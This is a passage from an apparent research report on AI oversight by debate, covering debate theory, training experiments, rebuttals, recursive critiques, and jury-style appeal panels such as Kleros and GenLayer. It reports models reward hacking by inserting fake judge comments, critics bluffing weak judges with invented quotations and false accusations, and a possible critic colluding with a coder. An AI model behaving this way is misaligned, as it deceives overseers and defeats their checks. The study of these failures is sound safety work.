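The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With *ρ* = 4, this is 1/64 at depth two and 1/4,096 at depth five, although the stake on the last bet is always 1. Training has to pick up this small difference, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a developer needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to get a useful signal, compared with *q*^*d* if a critic guesses where to look.

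The small payoff also makes the guarantee sensitive to rare failures. Under their second theorem, once neither debater can gain much by changing its strategy, the prover answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly, or more than 95% if *ε* is 1%. But this requires the prover to be able to answer every subclaim on all but a fraction *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, and to have a stable argument on all but the same fraction. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, each condition may fail on only about one question in 410,000. A real set of code-review questions is unlikely to stay within that limit.

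The estimator pays for depth as well. Its probabilities must be accurate enough that whatever a dishonest prover can still win from them is small compared with the honest prover's payoff. Halving this allowance multiplies the bound on its computation by four, so each extra level multiplies the bound by *ρ*², along with a smaller increase for the extra round. Wider splits are expensive for a different reason, since *q* subclaims have 2^*q* combinations of true and false. Leaving out constants, the length of the question and the accuracy target, the upper bound grows in proportion to

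*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *d*² × *ρ*^(2(*d*+1)).

The next table applies this formula to an argument with 4,096 elementary steps. The figures are illustrative, calculated from the bound, and useful only for comparing the rows.

| Width *q* | Depth *d* | Computation if *ρ* = 2 | Computation if *ρ* = *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| 4 | 6 | 9.7 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
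| 16 | 3 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

If *ρ* stays at 2, splitting each claim into four takes about 128 times fewer resources than splitting it in two, and about a billion times fewer than splitting it into 16. The honest prover's payoff is also higher with four-way splits, at 1/128 compared with 1/8,192 for two-way splits.

However, *ρ* usually changes with the width. It would stay at 2 if each claim needed a majority of its subclaims and all of them were true. If a claim needs every subclaim to be true, as when each step of a computation must be correct, *ρ* equals the width, and halving has the lowest bound (last column). A designer therefore needs to know how the subclaims support the conclusion before choosing the width and depth. These figures are upper bounds, so a better estimator could change the ranking.

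### True arguments that lose

Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. The estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, which gives every step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance at all. If the developer has set *ρ* to 2 and the debate has one level, an honest prover with a stable argument is guaranteed 1/4. The prover with this correct proof gets only 1/100, because that is the estimator's error on whichever step the prover picks.

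The protocol can't properly reward this proof without also rewarding a false one that has a single hidden flaw. It therefore rejects a true claim when every argument the prover can feasibly make for it is unstable. Obvious examples are claims that depend on a long chain of reasoning or a narrow majority. False claims still lose on average, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. But a protocol that rejects too much good work may be of little use to a developer who needs correct code approved.

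A prover needs only one stable argument, even if all the others are fragile. For example, a coder could add overlapping tests so that its conclusion still holds if a few of them turn out to prove nothing. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and leaving the less exact claims to debate.

### A simpler protocol with the same limit

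In October 2026 four of the same researchers published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protocol that removes the exponential dependence on width. The coder splits its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The critic then calculates *ρ* from those answers. If *ρ* exceeds the agreed limit, the coder loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on each one, and the debate moves down to it.

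In the drug example, the critic picks one of the studies that the coder has called supportive. If the coder is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of those answers must be false, so the critic has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one. Over *d* levels, the chance of catching a lying coder is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that minimum is one in 64, and 293 independent runs would have a 99% chance of catching the coder at least once. If each claim rested on 99 studies or other subclaims, the full tree would have 970,299 claims at the bottom.

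The guarantee now holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. But the class of arguments that can win is the same. A coder that says 50 of 99 papers support its claim will still fail the stability check even if it is right, because one wrong paper would reverse the majority.

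One loss is enough to expose a liar in this model because it assumes that judges make no mistakes and an honest coder never loses a run. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest coder has only about a 5% chance of getting through 293 runs without a loss. The developer would then have to compare loss rates, or send each loss to another judge before acting on it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is asking questions and receiving answers. If *ρ* is at least 4 at every split, and there are three levels with a different question at the end of each branch, the critic and the judge together need at least 52 human answers to be right 90% of the time. Each further level multiplies this minimum by four. The extra answers that deeper debates need are therefore due to the fragility of the argument, and cleverer rules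 won't remove that need unless they use something else about how people judge.

A developer might not need a second debater if a computation's result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI system can then prove its result to a judge who spot-checks a few of the answers. The paper also cites a proof that no such method can work efficiently for all computations, because some results depend on every answer being right. To make results less sensitive to wrong answers, it suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. According to Li and colleagues, however, the method needs the whole computation laid out as an explicit circuit from the start, whereas debaters can split a claim as they go.

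### A first attempt at training

The theorems prove that good strategies exist, but ordinary training may not find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with a stronger AI model in place of the human judge. They updated the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth step, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover as the theory requires.

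Neither side clearly learned its role. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training, not merely to scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because a model that can't split a claim sensibly would fail under almost any reward. They also kept the debates shallow to save computation and didn't construct any arguments with hidden flaws, so the results don't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

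## What experiments show about extra debate rounds

Training has gone better with a simpler form of debate, in which a critic attacks a solution and a judge decides whether to accept it. Google DeepMind published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026, and other groups ran smaller ones the same year. These experiments vary the number of exchanges before a judge, so they can't show whether moving to narrower claims helps.

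### Training before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, much as a new model would overtake an older one assigned to supervise it. The researchers used the answer keys only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

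When the judge read only the solution, the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%. Adding a critique raised the peak to 74.7%. Rewarding the solver from the answer key instead of the judge raised it to 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. These figures come from three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

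The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the solver began *reward hacking*, earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

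With a critic, the solver stayed near its peak accuracy, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training. Training was slower, however, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and used only half of each batch to improve solutions.

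### What the critics learned to do

The standard instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. But the critic earned reward only when the judge voted against the solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to nitpick, such as by asking whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. Nitpicking sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. Critics instructed to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward affected the critics' behavior far more than the wording of their instructions did.

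Kenton and colleagues then used the answer key to test the critic's abilities. The critic learned to tell whether a solution was right reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Either way, the critic could recognise errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept.

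In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Critics learned to bluff this judge, which was easily swayed. They invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put their accusations in bold or capitals. Their valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

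Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, where the solver's accuracy also rose but the critic won more and more often with spurious objections. The critic spoke last, and in the longer version it learned to call the solution correct at first and then incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. An extra round can therefore make things worse if it gives one side a final turn that the other can't answer.

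### Word limits and what they cost

In the first DeepMind trials, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and critics soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to trust longer text. A solver learns nothing from a critic that always wins, since good and bad solutions both lose. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They set no such limit on the solution.

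All three limits kept the game balanced enough for training and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy held up. The researchers think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge in any debate training that doesn't restrict them somehow.

A drawback of the limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. A critic that finds a subtle gap in a proof may have to leave out the steps the judge needs to see it, while an accusation of carelessness fits easily. More rounds might let each side explain a little at a time, but when the limit applies per turn, they also increase the total amount of persuasive text before a judge that favours length. A designer who adds a round should probably check the limit again.

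### When a rebuttal helped

With the weakened judge, both the reliability of the verdicts and the solver's accuracy improved when the judge saw a critique as well as the solution, and improved again when it also saw a rebuttal. The rebuttal brought the solver almost up to the accuracy it reached with the standard judge and a critique only. With the standard judge, preliminary experiments found no advantage from a rebuttal, because the critique was already enough to keep the verdicts stable.

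In its rebuttals, the solver answered the critic's bluffs with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to mathematical details after reading both sides. Kenton and colleagues treat this as only tentative evidence for extra turns.

Elasky and colleagues tested rebuttals without any training, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They used five pairs of models, each with a weaker model judging stronger debaters. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing from the solver alone. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The critic's opening speech accounted for the entire gain. Removing the rebuttals did not change the verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

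In the other two pairs, where the critics were no better than the judges at classifying answers, debate made no difference with or without rebuttals. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed for one pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead. Another round gives such a judge more to summarise but no new reason to check. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and because the test involved no training, it can't show how well a rebuttal resists reward hacking.

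Earlier experiments had also raised doubts about replies. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results with human debaters who could read a passage hidden from the judge, and in 2024 Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters in a similar setting. Results were more mixed in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which included tasks where the debaters had no hidden information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain of 4 percentage points from training the debaters. But the judge did about as well when two advocates argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other, or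 their refutations didn't help the judge much.

### Fifty critiques of every solution

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found rebuttals more useful. It imitated training by generating many answers and favouring those that did best before the judge. For each question, the debater model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. The cost limited the main test to 28 questions, drawn from programming contests, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

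On the programming questions, when there was only a judge, selecting solutions that succeeded with it made them less accurate. With a critic added, selection made them more accurate, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on the visual puzzles. On the Lean proofs, a rebuttal made the solver win more often, but its accuracy fell.

The rules for critics may explain part of the difference from Elasky and colleagues, whose critics could agree with a solution they thought correct. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede. It also switched off their hidden reasoning to save money, so they often announced several flaws and then realised that these weren't flaws. This made the judge suspicious even when they later found a real one. Such critics leave more for a rebuttal to correct. The judge's weakness explains the difference less well. Arcadia Alignment's judge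 normally answered in a single word, but letting it reason first changed the results on programming questions very little once a critic was present.

One of the programming examples shows how much a judge's estimate can depend on a critic's arithmetic. A solution used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point in a star-shaped network. Two critics tested it on a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row and must reach both ends. The formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work there, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The other calculated 4 and called this a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

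Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The walk takes one step to an end, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the other end. The critic was right that the formula fails but persuaded the judge with a wrong number. In a rebuttal, a careful debater could have corrected the number, but only by showing that the formula was wrong too, while a dishonest one could have attacked the number without mentioning the formula.

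The two projects' results also differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the most effective critiques was almost no better than using an ordinary critic, though its data were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The results likely differ because a solver in a long training run can learn which errors a fixed critic misses, while choosing among 50 solutions gives it much less opportunity to do so.

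### Critiques of critiques

Another way to add a round is to ask a new person to assess the earlier assessments. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer. The first person saw two answers to a multiple-choice question and wrote a critique that chose an answer. The next person saw both answers and two such critiques, and later levels followed the same pattern. Each level adds both more text and a new evaluator, so it combines an exchange with something like an appeal.

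The 32 participants became more accurate at every level on school mathematics and an English reading test. But a third-level critique depends on six earlier pieces of work, so it takes about as much effort as seven answers. Wen and colleagues therefore also calculated how accurate a majority vote at each lower level would be with the same total effort.

| Last step | Mathematics, one person | Mathematics, equal-effort vote | English, one person | English, equal-effort vote |
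|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 93.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

In mathematics, third-level critiques were 27 percentage points more accurate than one person's answer and 8 points more accurate than a vote among people who simply answered the question. Moving from a second-level vote to a third-level critique added fewer than two correct answers out of 64. So most of the apparent benefit came from the extra work, and some came from the critique structure.

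The extra levels helped less when people were checking an AI. Wen and colleagues chose questions on which the AI models, two versions of Qwen, did better than the participants. On mathematics with the larger model, people scored 44% on their own, 69% when they assessed its answers, 70% when they assessed its critiques, and 66% at the third level. The third level also lowered accuracy in two of the other three comparisons and raised it in the last. AI models assessing their own critiques mostly did not improve on their first answers. When both answers they started from were wrong, they rarely chose the right one, and one model did so only about 1% of the time.

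Nobody in these experiments had a reason to mislead the next person. Unlike the judge in a debate, an evaluator could also reject both sides and choose another answer. The results suggest that a second look at a critique can help a human judge, but the experiments didn't test what happens when the critic wants to win.

### Discussion without a judge

Researchers have published many more tests of *multi-agent debate*, in which several AI models discuss a question together. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version, aimed at making answers safer. Several models answer the same prompt, read one another's answers and may revise their own in the next round. A separate evaluator labels the answers only after the discussion ends, so the discussion isn't aimed at persuading it.

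Extra rounds of discussion usually add little after the first few. In *Reading the Room* (2026) the benefit roughly levelled off after three rounds, and in *When Order Matters* (2026) after four. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) reports that accuracy on one set of complex optimisation problems rose from 54.1% to 79.3% in the first round of discussion. On another difficult set, accuracy continued to rise slowly until the third round, but longer discussions could reduce accuracy on simpler problems.

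Other results are mixed. In *L-MAD* (2026), accuracy on legal questions gradually fell as discussions got longer, but *The Value of Variance* (2026) found gains of about 2 to 3 points for every five extra rounds, up to ten. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that adding participants was a better use of resources than adding rounds. On a set of mathematics problems, increasing the participants from two to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6%, while extra rounds slightly lowered it.

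Participants in a cooperative discussion run out of disagreement, after which another round adds little, so these results don't show that an adversarial debate should stop at three rounds. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of discussion about 141 mathematics items raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous verdicts that were wrong from one to seven. In that paper's main tests, on code, asking the models to look again without seeing anyone else's verdict removed most of the disagreement, so much of the convergence did not come from good arguments. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), where models decided whether documents were relevant to a search, found that going beyond two rounds pushed the remaining doubtful cases towards false agreement.

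In adversarial debate, a critic whose reward depends on the solution failing has no reason to join a consensus like this, but it may keep objecting after it has run out of good objections. *MADRAG* (2026) is closer to this situation because an advocate and a sceptic argue before a judge that grades essays. A second round sharply reduced the accuracy of the grades. *MADRAG* suggests this happened because longer debates wander and contradict themselves, which makes the judge's task harder.

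### When another round was worth having

Rebuttals helped most when critics made false claims that the judge couldn't check alone. In the code-review example, a judge who can only read the transcript may need the coder to trace the disputed function line by line to show why the critic is wrong, but a judge who can run the function doesn't. The trace also helps only if the judge uses it, and the judges in the two unsuccessful pairs in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues did not.

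A reply also has to contain something that helps settle the dispute. On programming questions, Arcadia Alignment told the solver to trace its code on any input that the critic said would break it. On Lean proofs, the solver could only describe in words why the proof should pass the proof checker, and the judge had no checker to run. For these proofs, giving the solver more time to think before it answered helped more than a debate of the same length. On the other two kinds of question, debate helped more than extra thinking. A developer should compare debate with extra thinking before adding another round, since a longer transcript always uses more compute and could be improving results only because the models are doing more work.

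Debate may help people in cases where it doesn't help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Hearing a single advocate produced no improvement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. The experiment didn't compare three turns with one, so it doesn't show which turn helped, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

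People who were less confident at the start gained more from the debate, and those who were very confident at the end were more often right. A protocol could therefore have the judge report its confidence after the critique and allow a rebuttal only if that confidence is low. AI judges would need a separate test, because a judge that has accepted an invented quotation may be very confident.

A developer can also replay debates with known answers, with and without the rebuttals, and count how many verdicts the rebuttals improve. If they improve few, the rebuttal is probably not worth including yet. The developer should repeat the test as training continues, because rebuttals might become necessary as the critics change. At Google DeepMind, critics often conceded early in training but had almost stopped doing so by the end.

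## Larger panels at each appeal

An appeal usually adds more judges, whereas a rebuttal adds more argument. In the United States, one judge normally runs a federal trial, three hear the appeal and nine sit on the Supreme Court. Several online dispute systems roughly double the panel with each appeal. An AI developer could copy them cheaply by calling a judge model 31 times instead of three, but the extra votes may add very little.

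### What the extra votes are worth

The usual argument for larger panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose each member of a panel is right with probability *p*, the members make their mistakes independently, and the majority decides. For an odd number of members *N*, the chance that the majority is right is

the sum of C(*N*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), for *k* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

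where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *N*. With three members who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.

| Members | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 50% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 50% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 50% | 35.2% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 50% | 29.0% |
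| 15 | 95.0% | 50% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 99.0% | 50% | 12.8% |

Enlarging the panel helps in the second column, has no effect in the third, and does harm in the last, where the members are usually wrong and a larger panel is more likely to decide wrongly. In the *w* + *q* rule for appeals, panel size affects *q*, the share of appeals the reviewers decide correctly. If each member is right 40% of the time, a panel of 31 reduces errors only when more than 87% of the appealed decisions are wrong.

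Appealed disputes tend to be the hard or misleading ones, so judges who do well overall can easily fall below 50% accuracy on them. A developer needs to measure judges' accuracy on appealed disputes before enlarging the panel.

Courts also have practical reasons to keep their largest panels for the top. The Supreme Court hears so few cases that it can give each one nine judges, which would be far too expensive for every trial. Its decisions also set rules for later cases, so its mistakes do more harm.

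### Whether the first judge's vote should count

An appeal to three new judges discards the vote of the judge who heard the case first. In *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, Levmore argues that most appeals should instead go to a single new judge. If that judge wants to reverse the decision, a second new judge joins, and the trial judge's view counts as one of three votes. Levmore points out that a third judge who breaks a tie is no more likely to be right than the first judge was.

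We can test this on the earlier example, in which 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and each reviewer is right 80% of the time. A "reading" below is one judge considering one appeal.

| Who hears the appeal | Readings if every loser appeals | Errors removed | Readings if losers choose well | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new judge | 1,000 | 0 | 240 | 112 |
| Levmore's panel | 1,320 | 96 | 384 | 99 |
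| Three new judges | 3,000 | 96 | 720 | 135 |

If every loser appeals, Levmore's panel removes as many errors as three new judges with less than half the work. The last two columns use the earlier appeal rates, at which two-thirds of the appealed decisions are wrong. The first judge's vote is then usually wrong, and counting it makes errors harder to reverse. At these rates, a single new judge who can reverse the decision alone removes more errors than Levmore's panel and does less work. The first vote should count only when the decision to appeal is weak evidence of who was right.

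### How Kleros doubles its juries

In Kleros, a dispute system with human jurors, people become eligible to serve by depositing a token called PNK, and a larger deposit gives them a better chance of selection (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021, *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*). Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so 3 jurors become 7, then 15, then 31. The appeal fee is the number of new jurors multiplied by the fee for each, so it also roughly doubles.

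Jurors who vote for the option that wins the last appeal share the fees and the deposits of jurors in their round who voted differently. This gives the first three jurors a reason to predict what a larger jury would decide. A lone dissenter whose vote matches the final ruling collects the full amount for that round.

A dispute can start in a specialised court, such as one for website quality. Once the jury passes a set size, the next appeal goes to a broader court with more jurors. This court is harder to attack, but its jurors may know less about the subject. The loss of expertise can outweigh the benefit of a larger jury. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority decision in 90% of cases, while 15 generalists who are each right 60% of the time do so in 79%. Under Kleros's policy, jurors in its General Court should therefore uphold a ruling if they lack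 the skills to judge it and see no evidence of an attack.

Lesaege and colleagues propose also using the margin of the last vote in a future version. If most of a court's jurors favoured one side, a jury of seven would vote 7–0 for the other less than 1% of the time. After a 7–0 vote, a second jury from the same court would therefore be unlikely to disagree, so the case would go straight to the broader court. An AI protocol could apply the same test before collecting another 15 votes from a judge model.

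Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, according to Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, but that total doesn't show whether the larger juries decide better. A designer would also need to know how many losers appealed, how many rulings the appeals reversed, and how often the reversals were right. The jurors may also be less varied than the formula assumes. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, report that people who can afford large deposits often dominate the juror pools. Kleros can also select the same person more than once for a case, so a jury with 15 votes may have fewer than 15 members.

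### What an appeal costs in Accord

Accord, a system Schuh describes for the Solana ledger, gives each juror one seat per panel and allows at most three appeals. The table shows the payments in units of *f*, the fee for one juror.

| Stage | Jurors | Total payment | Juror fees | Bond | Bounty pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 3 | 4*f* | 3*f* | – | *f* |
| First appeal | 7 | 15*f* | 7*f* | 7*f* | 2*f* |
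| Second appeal | 15 | 31*f* | 15*f* | 15*f* | 3*f* |
| Third appeal | 31 | 63*f* | 31*f* | 31*f* | 4*f* |

The person who files the dispute and each appellant pay an extra *f* into the bounty pool, which rewards appellants who turn out to be right. Schuh writes that the bond is returned when the dispute ends, though the formula for jurors' pay also allows for forfeited bonds. The pool grows by *f* with each appeal while the payment doubles, so after the third appeal the pool holds only 4*f*, compared with a payment of 63*f*.

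In Schuh's example, a client and a developer dispute 2,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and each juror's fee is 5. The third appeal costs 315 up front. An appellant who wins gets back the 155 bond and at most 20 from the pool, so winning still costs at least 140. Losing costs 160 if the bond comes back. The appeal is therefore worth making with even an 8% chance of success when 2,000 is at stake, but the appellant would need a 73% chance if only 200 were at stake.

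The last panel is worth less to a designer who cares about right answers rather than who wins. If each juror is right 70% of the time and losers appeal whether or not they deserve to win, moving from 15 jurors to 31 raises accuracy by four percentage points. In a dispute over 2,000 USDC, that gain is worth about 80 USDC, but the 31 jurors cost 155 USDC. On these assumptions, the last panel is worth its cost only when more than about 3,800 USDC is at stake.

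### Bribing the jury, or the victim

Schuh also treats larger panels as a defence against bribery. To keep a wrong ruling in place, an attacker has to bribe two of the first three jurors, then four of seven, eight of 15 and 16 of 31, or 30 in all. Each will want at least the fee *f* for an honest vote plus *λ*, the deposit that jurors lose for voting against the final ruling, so the bribes total at least 30(*f* + *λ*). In the example, *λ* is 200, so if jurors make their deposits in USDC, the attack costs 6,150 to win 2,000.

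A cleverer attacker might pay much less, because bribed jurors who end up on the winning side lose nothing. In what Schuh calls the p+e attack, the briber promises that if the wrong ruling fails, jurors who voted for it will get slightly more than they lost. If enough jurors trust the promise and vote for the wrong ruling, it wins and the briber pays nothing. Schuh responds that later panels could still overturn the ruling, and that a corrupt final ruling would destroy the value of the attacker's tokens.

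The cost of bribing 30 jurors also assumes that the victim appeals every bad ruling. If the victim gives up after the first, the attacker needs to bribe only two jurors, for 410 USDC. Schuh acknowledges that the attacker could pay the victim to let the 72-hour appeal window pass. A victim who thinks seven honest jurors would get the case right 87% of the time would want about 1,700 USDC not to appeal, which together with the bribes exceeds the 2,000 at stake. But a victim who expects to win only one time in three would accept about 630, leaving the attacker a profit of 960.

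Accord lets anyone appeal, even a bystander. Schuh describes early appeals as potentially "bounty-positive", but by the paper's formulas a bystander who pays 15*f* for the first appeal and turns out to be right gets back the 7*f* bond and at most 4*f* from the pool, a loss of at least 4*f*. So only someone with a stake in the result has a financial reason to appeal. Kleros deals with this better by letting outsiders pay one side's appeal fees and, if that side wins, share the other side's extra stake.

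In code review, the critic is in the victim's position. If it has learned in training to avoid appeals, or if it cooperates with the coder, a bad pull request only has to get past the first judge, however large the later panels are.

### AI models as jurors

GenLayer, another blockchain network, uses AI models instead of human jurors. The participants that check results for the network, called *validators*, each run a model they choose. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, a company post from May 2025, gives the example of an insurance contract that depends on whether a hurricane has hit Florida. The network picks five validators at random. One of them, the leader, proposes an answer, and the others each work out their own and vote on whether the leader's is equivalent. The company says this takes under an hour and typically costs under a dollar. At these prices a developer can afford almost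 any panel size, so the quality of the extra votes matters more than their cost.

Anyone can appeal a GenLayer result by posting a bond. As GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains, new validators first vote on whether to reopen the result. If they agree to, a new leader proposes another answer, and the original and new validators vote on it together. An appellant receives one and a half times the bond if the appeal succeeds and loses the bond if it fails. Seven new validators review the decision of the first five, and a successful appeal leads to a vote among 11. Later votes involve 23, 47 and 95 validators and eventually 1,000, according to the full list of sizes GenLayer published with its fee simulator. The simulator checks that payments add up for every possible sequence of votes, but it takes the votes as given, so it can't show whether larger groups reach better answers.

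In GenLayer, only the vote to reopen a case is limited to new validators, although the project's overview says that the appeal itself goes to a "fresh" set. The original validators vote again on the new decision, which has the same weakness as counting the trial judge's vote on appeal. Suppose the first five voted 4–1 for a wrong answer and nobody changes their vote. The right answer then needs the votes of five of the six newcomers to win a majority of 11. If each newcomer is right 70% of the time, the right answer wins in 42% of cases, compared with 92% for a panel of 11 new validators. The original validators may change their minds when they see the new leader's answer, but each is likely to run the same model on the same evidence as before.

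GenLayer cites Condorcet's theorem, arguing that validators with different models reason independently. The validators submit encrypted votes, so they can't copy one another into false agreement, as models can in an open discussion. But they can still make the same mistake separately, because their models share much of their training text and may all read the same misleading web page.

Even a modest amount of shared error removes most of the benefit of a large panel. Suppose that any model is right 80% of the time in 80% of disputes, but only 30% of the time in the other 20%, which contain a trap. Each model is then right 70% of the time overall. A panel of three is right in 76% of disputes and a panel of seven in 80%, but no panel of any size exceeds 81%. If models with the same 70% accuracy made independent errors, a panel of 31 would be right in 99% of disputes.

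A developer can test for this problem by giving pairs of models disputes with known answers. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9% of the disputes. In the example with traps, both are wrong on 13%. This small difference accounts for the whole drop from 99% to 80%.

Random selection can't create variety that the network lacks. If 60% of validators run the same model, that model has a majority on 68% of panels of five and on about 92% of panels of 47, so a larger panel makes it more likely that one model's votes will decide the appeal.

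### Who decides last

Nobody can correct the final level, so a weakness there affects every dispute that someone takes that far. Schuh gives an example from March 2025, when Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, relied on a system called UMA to settle disputed results. UMA's token holders vote in proportion to their holdings, and there is no randomly drawn jury. One participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market.

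A block with a quarter of the votes wins unless more than two-thirds of the other votes go against it. If some holders don't vote, the block has even more influence. Schuh contrasts this with a system that draws juries and gives every juror an equal vote, but drawing a jury wouldn't necessarily have helped. If someone controls a quarter of the juror seats on average and the other jurors are evenly divided, that person's side wins about 68% of the time with three jurors and about 92% with 31. A large block of votes has the most influence over unclear questions, which are also the most likely to reach the last level.

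Accord stops at 31 jurors. GenLayer's final group can include every active validator, up to a limit of 1,000. Kleros's last level is a vote that can split its token into two competing versions, so users can abandon the one an attacker controls. Schuh accepts that somebody with most of a pool's deposits could capture it, and advises against using a pool for disputes worth more than capturing it would cost.

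None of these panels would be a good last level of appeal for AI code review if its members only reread the transcript, because they could all be misled in the same way as the first judge. A few engineers who can run the function and look up the library version would bring new information.

### Overseers that check stronger models

A developer might prefer to make the last judge a stronger AI model, but then somebody has to check that model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The paper calculates how many steps give the best chance of success.

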